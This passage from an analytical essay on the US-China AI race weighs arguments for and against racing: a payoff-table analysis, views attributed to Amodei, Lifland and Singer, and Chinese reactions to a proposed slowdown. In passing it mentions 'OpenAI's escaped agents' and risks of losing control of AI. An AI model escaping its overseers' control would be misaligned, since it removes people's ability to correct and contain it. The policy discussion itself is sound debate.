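The saviour's reasoning is sound if the state is right about its rival and the rival is certain to deploy. But each state can reason this way about the other. According to Bauschard, Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. A Chinese official could point to OpenAI's escaped agents and conclude that the Americans are the careless ones. Both states would then hurry, even though at most one of them can be right about whose AI is safer.

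### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests, partly because alignment would remove only one of several dangers. A small group could use an aligned AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, or people could gradually hand control to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. They accept that aligned AI might help with these problems, but laws and treaties take time to make, and a race leaves less time for that.

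They also argue that speed harms alignment research. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that researchers learn most from advanced systems, which can also do some of the research. That reply is stronger now than it was a few years ago. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he thinks a slowdown makes sense now, because today's models are so informative that researchers need more time to learn from them.

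Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many generations ahead to dominate a rival, and theft or sabotage would make such a gap hard to reach. A very rapid burst of AI progress could create one, but would also make the winner more likely to lose control.

They summarize these objections in a table of payoffs. Each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. With these payoffs, a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would do better to race.

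Their case depends more on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does. If racing makes the rival certain to race, racing is worth 1. Restraint is worth 3 times the chance that the rival responds with restraint, so it is better if that chance is above one in three. They think such influence is realistic because, when they wrote in 2025, they saw little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Cooperation might also bring benefits that the table leaves out. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state that was more than 50% sure its rival would hold back would do better to hold back too, even if it had no influence over the rival.

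### What the leader would still need from its rival

Of the four conditions, only knowing whether its AI is aligned depends mainly on the leader. If alignment takes years, the rival must also slow down for the lead to be long enough. To contain a laggard's system, the leader would need early warning of accidents in foreign laboratories, and preferably a rival willing to adopt its safety methods. The leader can reduce theft by improving its security, but the rival decides whether to attack.

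A lead might help the leader get this cooperation. Anthropic expects it to give the United States more influence over safety in China and more leverage to persuade Beijing to cooperate. But the reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that the way a country pursues its lead can also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry called the essay, which supports chip restrictions, further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, accused Amodei of accepting that a slowdown would eventually require China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

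Singer suggests that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In that case, the leader would benefit from having an offer ready that does not require China to accept permanent second place.

Lifland recommends trying for an agreement before relying on a lead. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up some of the lead that the United States would need if negotiations failed, so it would have to decide in advance how many months it could spend on them.
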